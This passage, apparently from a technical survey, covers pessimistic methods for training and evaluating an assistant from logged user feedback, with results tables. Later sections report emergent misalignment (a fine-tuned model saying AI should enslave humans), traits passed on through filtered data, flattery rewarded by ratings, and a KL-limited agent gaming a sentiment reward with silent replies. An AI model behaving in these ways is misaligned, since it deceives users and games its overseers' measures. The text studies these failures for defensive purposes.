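- Each reply has a single underlying score, and the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one to the other. If preferences can go in circles, no method can have a single-policy guarantee, however large the log.
- The range R of the scores is small, because the bound contains the factor e²ᴿ. If people prefer the best reply to the worst 95% of the time, R is about 3 and the factor about 400.
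- The developer chooses β to suit C*, which nobody knows. A choice that ignores C* still gives a guarantee, but with C* in place of its square root.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline. The table gives the share of comparisons won, with standard errors over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
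|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

At the usual setting, in the first row, there is no detectable difference between DPO and χPO. A bad setting does less damage under χPO, which matters a lot to someone who can't try several settings on live users. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO, though, because the same β means a much stronger penalty under χPO. χPO also got worse with four passes at β = 0.05.

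The method needs pairs of replies, but each user in an assistant's log saw and rated only one, so a developer would have to adapt it. Huang, Zhan and colleagues also analyse a version that first fits a reward model and then applies the chi-squared penalty during ordinary reinforcement learning, and they prove a similar guarantee for it. This version should also work with a reward model fitted to single ratings.

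A second difficulty is that the chi-squared penalty needs a more accurate record of propensities than the KL penalty does. In the earlier example, small errors in recomputed log-probabilities made w too large by a factor of 7.4, but ln w too large by only 2. The theorem also treats a whole reply as one decision, so it does not cover how that reply affects the rest of the conversation.

### A supervised loss on the logged replies

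DPO has another weakness, which developers have tried to fix more simply. Its loss depends only on how the probabilities of two replies change relative to each other, so training can lower both as long as the rejected reply's probability falls further. The lost probability goes to replies that are not in the log. In the four-reply example with a small β, DPO lowers the probability of every logged reply, including the decent one.

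An obvious remedy is to add a term that rewards the model for giving logged replies a high probability, as in supervised training. The new objective is the DPO objective plus α times the average log-probability of replies from the reference model. The term adds almost no computation, and earlier researchers proved a single-policy guarantee for this method.

That proof assumes that the set of candidate policies is *convex*, meaning that averaging the probabilities of any two candidates gives another candidate. Neural networks of a fixed size do not form a convex set. Huang, Zhan and colleagues show that the guarantee fails without convexity, and that in their example the method makes the same mistake as DPO. For a real language model, the extra loss therefore only keeps the policy near the logged replies. In the summarisation test described next, a method of this type won 34.0% of comparisons,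 while plain DPO won 38.8%.

### Making the reward model itself pessimistic

A distance penalty applies to every unusual reply, good or bad. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, instead lower the reward model's scores before training the policy. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and adjusts it to minimise

(average score of selected replies − average score of reference replies) + β × prediction loss.

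A program produces each selected reply by drawing 64 replies from the old model and keeping the one with the highest score. The prediction loss measures how badly the reward model predicts people's choices between logged replies. Each training step draws new replies, selects those with the highest current scores, and lowers their scores relative to those of the reference replies.

Suppose the reward model gives very high scores to summaries that end in a string of exclamation marks, and that no such summary appears in the comparisons. PET lowers these scores because doing so doesn't affect the prediction loss. If people had often preferred such summaries in the data, lowering the scores would make the predictions worse and raise the loss, which would limit how far PET lowered them. PET therefore lowers scores most where the data support them least, as an uncertainty penalty is meant to do.

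PET guarantees that selecting replies with its pessimistic scores does about as well as selecting them with any other candidate reward model's scores, provided the candidates include the true reward model and the data cover the policy that the other model's scores produce. Coverage depends on how much candidate reward models that agree on the data can disagree about that policy's replies, not on probability ratios. The guarantee applies only to policies that draw replies and select one, and only to the exact solution of the minimisation, which gradual training may not reach.

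Xu and colleagues nevertheless used the scores to train a policy by reinforcement learning, again with a billion-parameter model and Reddit posts. Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, judged the policy's summaries against human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Comparisons won | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
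| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model failed badly, while training on the pessimistic one gave the best result in the table. The policy trained on the pessimistic model had an extremely large divergence of 114, so a large divergence does not by itself make a policy bad. Combining the KL penalty with the pessimistic reward model was worse than using either alone, probably because the combination penalized the policy twice for the same uncertainty.

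The best pessimistic policy beat ordinary training with a KL penalty by only 0.6 percentage points. Xu and colleagues also tested χPO, which had a win rate of 39.2%. In direct comparisons with other methods, the PET policy won between 50.1% and 72.0% of the time. Several well-tuned methods therefore perform about equally on this task.

PET did better on a second task, in which a model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Its continuations had an average probability of 98.3% of being positive, compared with 95.0% for DPO and 92.8% for χPO. The program that scored the continuations had also produced the training preferences, so the score measures exactly what the data rewarded. In a log of user ratings, the reward rarely matches the goal this closely.

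PET mainly requires computing power, since each adjustment of the reward model takes dozens of new replies. It requires no new user reactions, and it should also work with thumbs-up ratings if the prediction loss measures errors in predicting those ratings.

### Caution when choosing among drafts

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and use the reward model to choose a reply when a user sends a message. In *best-of-N* sampling, the old model writes N drafts and the program sends the one with the highest score. More drafts raise the chance that one is excellent, but also the chance that the reward model badly overrates one. A reply that the old model writes with probability 0.0001 appears in 63% of batches of 10,000 drafts, and if the reward model overrates it enough, the program sends it whenever it appears.

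Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that the shortfall of best-of-N has one part that shrinks like C*/N and another that can grow like √N × ε. With ε = 0.01 and constants left out, the second part is 0.04 for 16 drafts and 0.9 for 8,192. Their alternative applies the chi-squared penalty to the choice of draft:

1. Draw N drafts and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ for which the weights max(0, (score − λ)/β) average 1.
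3. Go through further drafts, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and send the first one accepted.

Suppose 90 of 100 drafts score 0.60, nine score 0.70 and one scores 0.95. Best-of-100 sends the draft that scores 0.95. With β = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.51 and that draft's weight is 4.4, so replies like it rise from 1% to 4.4% of what users receive. With β = 0.01, their share rises to 32.5%, and drafts that score 0.60 are never sent. The program needs an average of about five drafts to accept one with β = 0.1, and about 38 with β = 0.01.

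The guarantee has the same form as the bound for the chi-squared penalty above, and drawing more drafts does not weaken it. Huang, Block and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only the drafts, their probabilities and their scores can reduce the resulting error by more than a constant factor. Best-of-N can match this only when no single reply is much more likely under the comparison policy than under the old model.

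In the experiments, a small language model answered questions with known answers, and four reward models of different sizes scored the drafts. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, accuracy changed as follows, in per cent of the accuracy of a single draft:

| Size of reward model | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | −5.6 ± 1.1 | +0.9 ± 0.9 |
| 2 billion | +4.1 ± 1.1 | +5.6 ± 0.9 |
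| 3 billion | +12.1 ± 1.0 | +12.0 ± 0.9 |
| 7 billion | +13.1 ± 1.0 | +12.4 ± 0.9 |

Pessimism prevented a drop in performance with the weakest reward model but made no clear difference with the two strongest. It often had the higher average on harder mathematics and on chemistry questions, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison favours pessimism because Huang, Block and colleagues used the best β for their method but a fixed N of 8,192 for best-of-N. A developer who could find the right N would gain less from switching to their method.

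In this approach, the old assistant that wrote the logged replies also writes the new drafts, so a reward model fitted to the log is most accurate on the kind of text it has to score. The developer can also adjust β or return to the old behaviour immediately, without retraining. However, the assistant has to write several drafts for every reply, and the user has to wait for them.

### Hidden pessimism in training on stale data

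Some training methods are pessimistic even though their designers did not derive them that way. In large training runs for mathematical reasoning, the model learns from answers written by a slightly older version of itself. Importance weights can correct for the difference between the two versions but make training unstable, so some recent methods leave them out. For each answer, these methods compute an *advantage* A, which is the answer's reward minus a baseline for the same problem, and adjust the model to bring β ln w as close as possible to A.

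This should make w equal to exp(A/β), the same exponential rule as in DPO. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, show that it usually doesn't, because the probabilities have to sum to 1. The model instead moves towards weights that satisfy

ln w + τw = A/β

where the value of τ depends on the baseline. If τ is 0, the exponential rule holds. If τ is positive, w grows much more slowly for answers with a large advantage, and τ = 1 gives the same rule as χPO. If τ is negative, the model chases high rewards even more aggressively than under the exponential rule.

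The baseline in the original derivation of these methods makes τ negative. In practice, developers had computed the baseline with a separate, larger β because that worked better. Sakhi and colleagues show that this adjustment pushes τ back towards positive values. Their version sets A to the reward minus the group's average reward plus β, which guarantees that τ is at least 1.

Sakhi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using answers from versions of the model 32 to 256 training steps old. With their baseline, training remained stable for β from 0.1 down to 0.001 and at every age tested. With the original baseline, the model's answers lost variety and its accuracy fell when β was small, and training was unstable with older data. But they compared their method with the version that uses a single β, not with the adjusted version that developers had found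 to work, so the experiment supports their explanation better than it supports switching to the new baseline.

The result describes the policy that training aims for, but it is not a coverage guarantee because it does not limit the shortfall. New answers also kept arriving and a program checked them, whereas a log of user conversations may be months old and has much noisier rewards.

### Learning from whole conversations

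All these methods treat a reply as a single decision. In a conversation, the chi-squared measure multiplies with each turn, as importance weights do, so a penalty on the whole conversation would allow hardly any change to the model. Methods that learn from complete conversations therefore tend to use other shortcuts.

Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, train a model to imitate logged conversations in proportion to their rewards. The objective is the average of

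reward of the conversation × sum of the log-probabilities of the assistant's replies.

The method is ordinary supervised training with each conversation weighted by its reward. A conversation with a reward of 1 counts twice as much as one with 0.5, and one with 0 does not count. The method requires neither propensities nor a reward model.

Replacing w with 1 + ln w gives a lower bound on the new policy's value, provided that rewards are not negative, because w is never smaller than 1 + ln w. At w = 2 the replacement is 1.69, but at w = 1,024 it is only 7.9, so the bound is tight only for the old policy and becomes very loose as the new policy differs more from it.

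Applied to the spreadsheet log, the method would set each strategy's share in proportion to its number of uses times its average rating. Asking first would rise from 7.4% of replies to 7.8%, and coaching from 0.07% to 0.09%. The expected rating would increase by 0.0002. This is safe because the shares barely change. However, the method has no coverage guarantee and doesn't penalize strategies with few records. It would increase the share of coaching by a larger factor than that of asking first, based on four ratings.

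To make learning more effective, Mukherjee and colleagues also subtract the average reward for the same opening question and divide by the standard deviation. Conversations with below-average rewards then have negative weights, and the lower bound no longer holds. On the spreadsheet log, immediate answers have ratings slightly below the overall average, so their probability would keep falling as long as training continued. Mukherjee and colleagues stop training after one pass through the data. Computing the average also requires several conversations that start with the same question, which are easy to simulate but rare in a real log.

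They tested both versions on 500 simulated conversations for each of several question-answering benchmarks and reported higher rewards than with supervised training or DPO. Because they simulated the conversations, the results show little about how the method handles real users' reactions.

*Grounded in Reality* describes Learn-to-Ask, the method that produced the pharmacy assistant from the first section. Its log contains real conversations led by human pharmacists. At each turn, a language model reads the rest of the conversation and lists the important facts that the pharmacist later found out. The new assistant then writes its own question for the same turn, and another model grades the question 1 if it asks precisely for one of those facts, 0.5 if it is only relevant, and 0 otherwise.

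The assistant must also decide whether to continue or stop. If its decision differs from the pharmacist's, the main reward is zero, even if its question is good. The developers removed generic facts from the lists, because a model that learns pharmacists often ask about pregnancy may start asking everyone about it. They also checked the automatic lists and grades against a small set of human judgements.

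Training used 1,600 conversations and testing used 400. A 7-billion-parameter model more than tripled its share of precisely targeted questions and stopped at the right point over 92% of the time. According to the company's own evaluation, the assistant in the live service completed its task more often than human experts did.

This is encouraging evidence that training on a log can produce an assistant that works with real people. But Learn-to-Ask rewards agreement with an expert, so it avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is estimating how a patient would have reacted to a different question. A useful question that no pharmacist asked gets little or no reward, so the method can't discover a better strategy than the experts'. It also has no coverage guarantee, because training uses only histories that the pharmacists produced, and the assistant may reach histories unlike any of them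 after asking a few questions of its own.

Most assistants' logs contain no expert replies to imitate, but they do show how users responded. One can fine-tune a model on the replies that users seemed to like, which is reward-weighted training with rewards of 0 and 1. Liu, Zhang and Choi got mixed results from signals of this kind (see the first section). Scoring a complaint such as "no, the other column" as 0 also discards the user's description of what was wrong.

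*Self-distillation* uses that information without turning it into a score. The model processes the logged conversation twice, once without the user's follow-up message and once with it. Including the complaint might lower the probability of "column A" from 0.7 to 0.05. Training then moves the predictions the model makes without the complaint towards those it makes with it. In the test by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, the larger model fixed more of the faulty replies when it was given the complaint, which suggests that complaints contain information a model can learn from.

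Self-distillation has no coverage guarantee. It tends to stay near the old model because the training target is the same model given one more message, the user's follow-up, but the method doesn't measure how many users support a change. The extra message also biases the model toward guessing instead of asking. If 30% of users who send a certain request mean column B, the model learns to guess B about 30% of the time. Asking which column the user means might be better, but the training target will rarely include that question because the follow-up already answers it.

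## What the penalty keeps out and what it lets through

The guarantees for these training methods are about average reward, which can stay high despite rare disasters, so a developer also needs to know what the new assistant will say. If one reply in 10,000 does serious harm and scores 0 instead of 1, the policy's value falls by only 0.0001, which is negligible next to the penalties calculated so far.

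### A price or a ban

An uncertainty penalty lowers the score of an untested reply but doesn't rule the reply out. Suppose the reward model gives an untested reply a score of 0.95 with a penalty of 0.20, and a well-tested reply a score of 0.70 with almost no penalty. The untested reply still wins, with a penalized score of 0.75. If the penalty is a valid bound, this is the right choice on average, but it may surprise a developer who expects a pessimistic method to stick to tested behaviour. The penalty would have to be more than 0.25 to keep this reply out, and larger still if the reply's original score were higher.

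A hard support limit removes an action when its propensity is below a threshold τ, however high its score. PolicyLift has such a limit. It picks a strategy, then samples from the old assistant until a reply with that strategy appears. The limit can also exclude good strategies, but it bounds the assistant's behaviour even if the reward model is completely wrong.

With an unlimited number of draws, picking a strategy with propensity p makes each of its replies 1/p times as likely as before. If the new policy picks the strategy with probability q, a reply that the old assistant wrote with probability μ(a) therefore has a new probability of

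q × μ(a) / p ≤ μ(a) / τ

because q is at most 1 and the policy may pick only strategies for which p is at least τ. With τ = 0.1, a harmful reply that the old assistant wrote once in 100,000 times can reach at most 1 in 10,000. Adding up over replies gives the same bound for any group of them, such as all replies that recommend a dangerous dose. The developer doesn't have to define the group in advance.

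The bound depends on correct propensities, which Schweisthal and colleagues have to estimate in practice. If a strategy's propensity is estimated at 0.1 but is really 0.01 in some context, its replies can become 100 times as likely there. Their cap on the number of draws also limits the increase, and this limit doesn't depend on propensities. With 20 draws and one ordinary reply as a fallback, the user receives one of 21 drafts, so no reply becomes more than 21 times as likely. By the same reasoning, sending the best of N drafts multiplies any reply's probability by at most N.

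A limit on KL divergence allows much larger changes. Under a limit of 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), the new policy may send that 1-in-100,000 reply about 90% of the time. Even a limit of 0.1 nats allows it in 1.6% of cases, which is 1,600 times as often as before. The chi-squared penalty penalizes such a jump far more heavily but still doesn't forbid it.

### How untested behaviour returns

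A penalty protects the developer only if it is large where the reward model is wrong. As with the five reward models in the previous section, several models can overrate the same reply, which makes the penalty small. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) are reluctant to endorse ensembles where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. Five copies of one network trained on the same log are unlikely to meet that standard.

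The penalty doesn't help the assistant choose between replies to a new kind of request if all of them are equally untested. Suppose a spreadsheet program changes its formula language after the log ends. Every reply about the new language is then untested, including the one the old assistant would have given. If three possible replies score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and each has a penalty of 0.4, the assistant still picks the first, as it would have without pessimism, even though the log doesn't support that score. The penalty could help only if the assistant had an alternative whose value is better known, such as passing the request to a person.

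A new policy can also produce conversations that are rare in the log even when each reply is common there. Suppose the old assistant endorsed whatever the user had just said in 30% of its turns, and users liked it. The log then covers endorsement well, and a new policy might choose it every time. But under the old assistant, a user with a worrying theory about a neighbour had only about a 1 in 170,000 chance of hearing ten endorsements in a row, so the log contains almost no evidence of how that affects people.

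Each turn in this example raises the probability of endorsement by a factor of 3.3, which a threshold of 0.1 permits. But these factors multiply over the turns, and Jiang and Xie note that over H steps the total stays moderate only if each factor exceeds 1 by no more than about 1/H. For ten turns, a factor of 1.1 per turn gives 2.6 overall, which leaves little room to improve the assistant. A developer should therefore add up the divergence over whole conversations. In this example it totals 12 nats, although it is only 1.2 nats per turn.

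### Narrow training, broad changes

Training can also change how a model responds to requests unrelated to its training data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. It also gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% for the later GPT-4.1. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

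The effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the intent the examples seem to imply, and not only on their content. That possibility is worrying for a developer whose log rewards flattery or confident wrong answers, though these experiments used deliberately bad examples instead of user ratings.

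The effect varies widely. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models and found the effect consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They also note that the 20% figure comes from eight questions selected for their interesting answers, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. But other data can strongly affect smaller models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

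A real log is mostly ordinary conversation, which should help limit broad misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that such misalignment depends on the share of incorrect answers in the training data. With natural data written by people, it appeared only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The researchers also used 200 benign examples to completely remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on such quick recoveries, because it found that a similar one depended largely on differences in reply length. After equalising the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign models.

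Studies also disagree about whether stopping training early can prevent misalignment. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, the models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that showed misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the task performance. Betley and colleagues had concluded from a 32-billion-parameter model that learning the task and becoming misaligned overlap too much for this to work. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found no learning schedule that gave clearly better broad alignment at a similar training loss. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as safe if its misalignment was not statistically significant, so some of their "safe" models may have been mildly misaligned. Stopping early seems worth trying, but the developer can find the right moment only by testing the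 model on questions unrelated to the task.

A penalty for moving away from the old model does help here. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on four harmful datasets and measured how often it gave misaligned answers to general questions:

| Training data | No defence | KL penalty | 5% selected safety data |
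|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Each figure comes from a single run, but the reductions are large and consistent. The coverage theorems do not imply these reductions, because Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty only on the training examples, and the mathematics does not establish how this affects answers on other subjects.

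The KL penalty was less effective against the harmful behaviour in the training data. It reduced the share of misaligned answers to medical questions only from 52% to 36%. It also blocked some harmless learning. When the researchers trained the model on arithmetic with the operators' meanings swapped, it solved 30% to 38% of the problems without the penalty and at most 1% with it. The penalty did not hurt performance on questions in Faroese, a language the model could barely use. It may obstruct learning most when the new behaviour contradicts an existing one, which can be the behaviour a developer wants to change.

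The last column of the table shows an alternative that did not have this drawback. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in ordinary good answers, choosing ones to which deliberately misaligned models assigned a much lower probability than the aligned model did. They excluded refusals because too many made the model's other answers less coherent.

A model can still learn bad behaviour from a log after developers delete the bad replies. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, models became misaligned after training on number sequences written by a misaligned model, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it is still unknown why narrow training has such broad effects, and different training data produce different kinds of misconduct. Developers can avoid this way of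 passing on bad behaviour by leaving the language model unchanged and learning only which of its replies to send, as PolicyLift does.

### Untested is not the same as unsafe

All these routes matter because untested behaviour may be harmful. But a log can contain thousands of examples of a harmful behaviour, and pessimism will then treat it as safe to repeat. Even a behaviour that has never caused visible harm may do so occasionally. If a reply harms users at a rate r, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives an upper limit of about

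r ≈ 3 / n

with 95% confidence. After 3,000 cases without harm, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. For an assistant with a million conversations a day, that is 1,000 harmed users daily. If reviewers notice only half of all harms, the limit doubles to 1 in 500.

The 1-in-100,000 rate in the earlier example was an assumption, and a developer would need to check about 300,000 replies and find no harm to support it. With only 3,000 such replies, the old policy's rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, and a threshold of 0.1 would allow the new policy's rate to rise to 1 in 100. A developer would do better to check 3,000 old replies that use the strategy the new policy will choose. PolicyLift sends users the same mixture of replies, so the limit of 1 in 1,000 would apply directly to the new policy's replies, provided the requests are similar too.

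Limits on untested behaviour can block improvements as well as harms. Suppose the old assistant answered every question about how many pills would be fatal, and never refused or suggested a crisis line. Refusal is then untested, so a hard limit excludes it and a KL penalty heavily penalizes it. If the old assistant had a one in 100,000 chance of refusing, a threshold of 0.1 would let the new assistant refuse at most once in 10,000 times.

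The reasons for refusing such requests come from medical and ethical knowledge, and old conversations could add little to it, however many there were. The developer should therefore add the refusal through a separate rule or separate training, and exempt it from the penalty. The AI Clinician's developers did something similar when they retrained their sepsis policy with negative rewards for breaking experts' safety rules.

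### Pessimism about unknown dangers

A developer can write rules only for dangers that somebody has thought of. Cohen and Hutter (2020) argue in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will also avoid dangers that nobody has specified.

Their agent starts with a very large collection of models of the world and a degree of belief in each, which it updates from experience. At every step it selects the most credible models until together they account for a share β of its belief, for instance 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best expected reward under the worst of these models. It can also hand the decision to a mentor, such as a human expert, and is more likely to do so the more reward it thinks the mentor might gain.

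The proof uses the fact that, for any event that has never happened, such as the agent deleting a company's records, one of the models matches the true world until that event and then predicts zero reward forever. Because its predictions are correct until the event happens, no experience before then can count against it. If β is close enough to 1, this model stays among those the agent considers, so any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses another plan or, if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, asks the mentor.

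The chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true model and c is the belief in the disaster model relative to it. The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, then β must be 0.9999999 to bring the risk down to 1%. Cohen and Hutter reply that w could be made much larger in practice by letting the agent first learn from a long period in which the mentor acts.

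Despite this extreme caution, the agent does more than copy the mentor. In the long run, it earns at least as much reward as the mentor and asks for help less and less. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 0.5, and the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time.

The result has demanding assumptions:

- The collection of models contains the true one, and is rich enough to contain a disaster version for each event of concern.
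- The mentor is available throughout and would not cause the disaster either.
- The event has no precedent. If it has happened once, the theorem no longer applies.
- The agent can do the calculations, which are intractable for any realistic collection of models.

This argument relies on hypotheses in which all goes well until the assistant first recommends a certain drug, and then something terrible happens. The pessimistic methods in the earlier sections don't include such hypotheses, because a linear model or a small ensemble of networks extrapolates smoothly from the log. Their uncertainty penalty reflects only the uncertainty within a narrow family of explanations. The theorem also applies to an agent that keeps learning and can ask for help, while an offline developer has only the log.

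In an informal discussion, Cohen and Hutter suggest that pessimism can also help when it is unclear what the reward measures. For example, the flattering strategy D has an average rating of 0.72 but solves only half of the problems. Suppose that answering at once (strategy A) has a rating of 0.62 and solves 60%. A developer who is unsure whether ratings or solved problems matter can judge each strategy by its lower figure, and would then choose A, with 0.60, over D, with 0.50. Cohen and Hutter don't claim to have settled the matter, and the method works only if someone includes the right interpretation of the reward among those considered.

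### Why a limit to an imitative model can fail

Cohen and Hutter, with Bengio and Russell, later examined the more common safeguard, a limit on the KL divergence from a model that imitates trusted behaviour. They show that a policy can stay close to the imitator and still be far from the people it imitates. Suppose a trusted person would never send a certain reply, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 because it can't rule it out. A policy that matches the imitator, sending the reply once in 1,000 times, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

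Their main theorem uses a construction like the one in the earlier proof, but with the opposite effect. An ideal imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people behave and gives simpler ones more weight. One hypothesis is that they act as usual until some new event and then switch to a simple strategy that maximizes the reward. No data from before the event can count against this hypothesis. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits of code, the imitator still gives it about a millionth of its belief. A policy that makes the switch therefore has a total divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats, however long it continues. This policy can exploit whichever hypothesis permits the most reward, whereas the pessimistic agent was safe because it planned for the worst hypothesis.

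More training data helps very little. It can rule out switches after events that have already happened, but new events keep occurring, and the simplest new event becomes more complex extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral wrote a student's side of a conversation, and a trained agent wrote the teacher's side. The agent earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive, and its total divergence from Mixtral was capped at 10 or 20 nats. The agent learned to send empty replies, and the student then did the same, which the reward program scored as neutral, at 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty replies, after which more empty replies were likely under Mixtral.

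A divergence of 10 nats means that the behaviour had a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. Another language model judged the original Mixtral's conversations better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time, and better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, the agent was silent at least as often, although the average divergence per token was smaller.

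The experiment supports the claim that training can amplify simple behaviour that the imitator did not rule out. The harm it showed was mild, and it didn't test whether the most rewarding strategies are simple. The theorem applies to an ideal imitator that nobody can build. Its relevance to safety depends on near-maximal reward being a sign of bad behaviour, a premise Cohen and colleagues take from earlier work on flawed rewards.

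A developer with a log has one advantage over this setting, because the reference policy is usually the old assistant that users dealt with, rather than an imitation of it. But the developer trusts only the behaviour in the log, and the old assistant also gives small probabilities to replies it never sent. In an unfamiliar situation, those probabilities are no better tested than an imitator's.

Changing the measure of distance may help in some cases, but Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance, which adds up differences in probability, is worse than KL divergence, because all the added probability goes to the actions with the highest estimated value. They don't analyse a cap on probability ratios. A cap of 10 per reply would stop a sudden switch, since the probability of a first step could rise only from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000. It would still allow a gradual switch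 through six replies that each had a probability of 0.1.

Their own proposal is a pessimistic imitator, which uses several credible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three models give a direct answer probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, and a risky answer probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The pessimistic imitator assigns 0.5 to the direct answer and 0 to the risky one, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.5. If the true model is among those considered, any policy within a KL limit of this imitator is also within the same limit of the person, so it can't do anything the person would never do.

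Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model, and Cohen and colleagues present no experiments with one. The imitator also needs someone it can ask for help. A deployed assistant could hand difficult requests to a human or admit that it doesn't know, but if the old assistant never did either, the log contains no evidence of how users would react.

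## Testing the new policy before and during release

Training a candidate policy provides little evidence of how it will perform with users, so a developer can test it in stages. The first tests need only the log and computing power, and the last ones expose a limited share of real users to the policy. This order lets the developer reject most bad candidates before any user encounters them.

### Three estimates from one log

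Off-policy evaluation estimates the candidate's value from conversations that the old assistant had. There are three standard estimators:

- *Importance sampling* multiplies each logged rating by its importance weight and averages the results over the log.
- *Regression*, or the direct method, fits a model that predicts the rating of any reply, then averages its predictions for the replies the candidate would give.
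- The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the regression estimate and adds the average over the log of weight × (actual rating − predicted rating).

Suppose a log holds 1,000 spreadsheet requests, half short and half long. The old assistant asked a clarifying question after 100 of the short requests, and users gave 80 of those questions a thumbs-up. It also asked one after 20 of the long requests, and users gave 8 of those a thumbs-up. If those rates are typical, a policy that always asks has a value of 0.60, the average of 0.8 for short requests and 0.4 for long ones. The plain average over the 120 logged questions is 0.73, because most of them followed short requests.

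Importance sampling gives each question a weight of 5 after a short request and 25 after a long one, so its estimate is (80 × 5 + 8 × 25) / 1,000 = 0.60. A regression model that ignores request length predicts 0.73 for every question, so its estimate is 0.73. This is too low by 0.07 for short requests and too high by 0.33 for long ones. The doubly robust method applies the same weights to these errors, which gives a correction of −0.13 and brings the estimate back to 0.60.

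The last column of the table shows what happens if the log wrongly records the propensity after long requests as 0.08 instead of 0.04:

| Estimator | Correct propensities | One wrong propensity |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Regression that ignores length | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Doubly robust, regression ignores length | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Doubly robust, regression includes length | 0.60 | 0.60 |

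The doubly robust estimate is right on average if either the propensities or the regression model is right, but it can be biased if both are wrong. It can also be very imprecise because, like the importance-sampling estimate, it is sensitive to single ratings. One more thumbs-up after a long request would raise the importance-sampling estimate by 0.025.

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) shows that the correction can vanish when the actions are whole replies. The candidate policy would almost never write the exact text of a logged reply, so nearly all the weights are close to zero. The doubly robust estimate is then almost the same as the regression estimate.

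Their alternative compares replies by meaning. A program turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content, and each of the candidate's replies passes its share of the weight to the most similar rated reply in the log. In their simulations, this gave smaller errors than the other estimators. But the most similar reply in the log may still be very different from the new one. For a policy that always coaches, the method would put most of the weight on the four coaching replies in the log, so the log still needs enough replies like the candidate's.

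*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared 13 estimators for ranking five policies, using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models. It treated GPT-5's grades as the ground truth. Reweighting the log put a pair of policies in the right order 38% of the time, or 47% with smoothed weights, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

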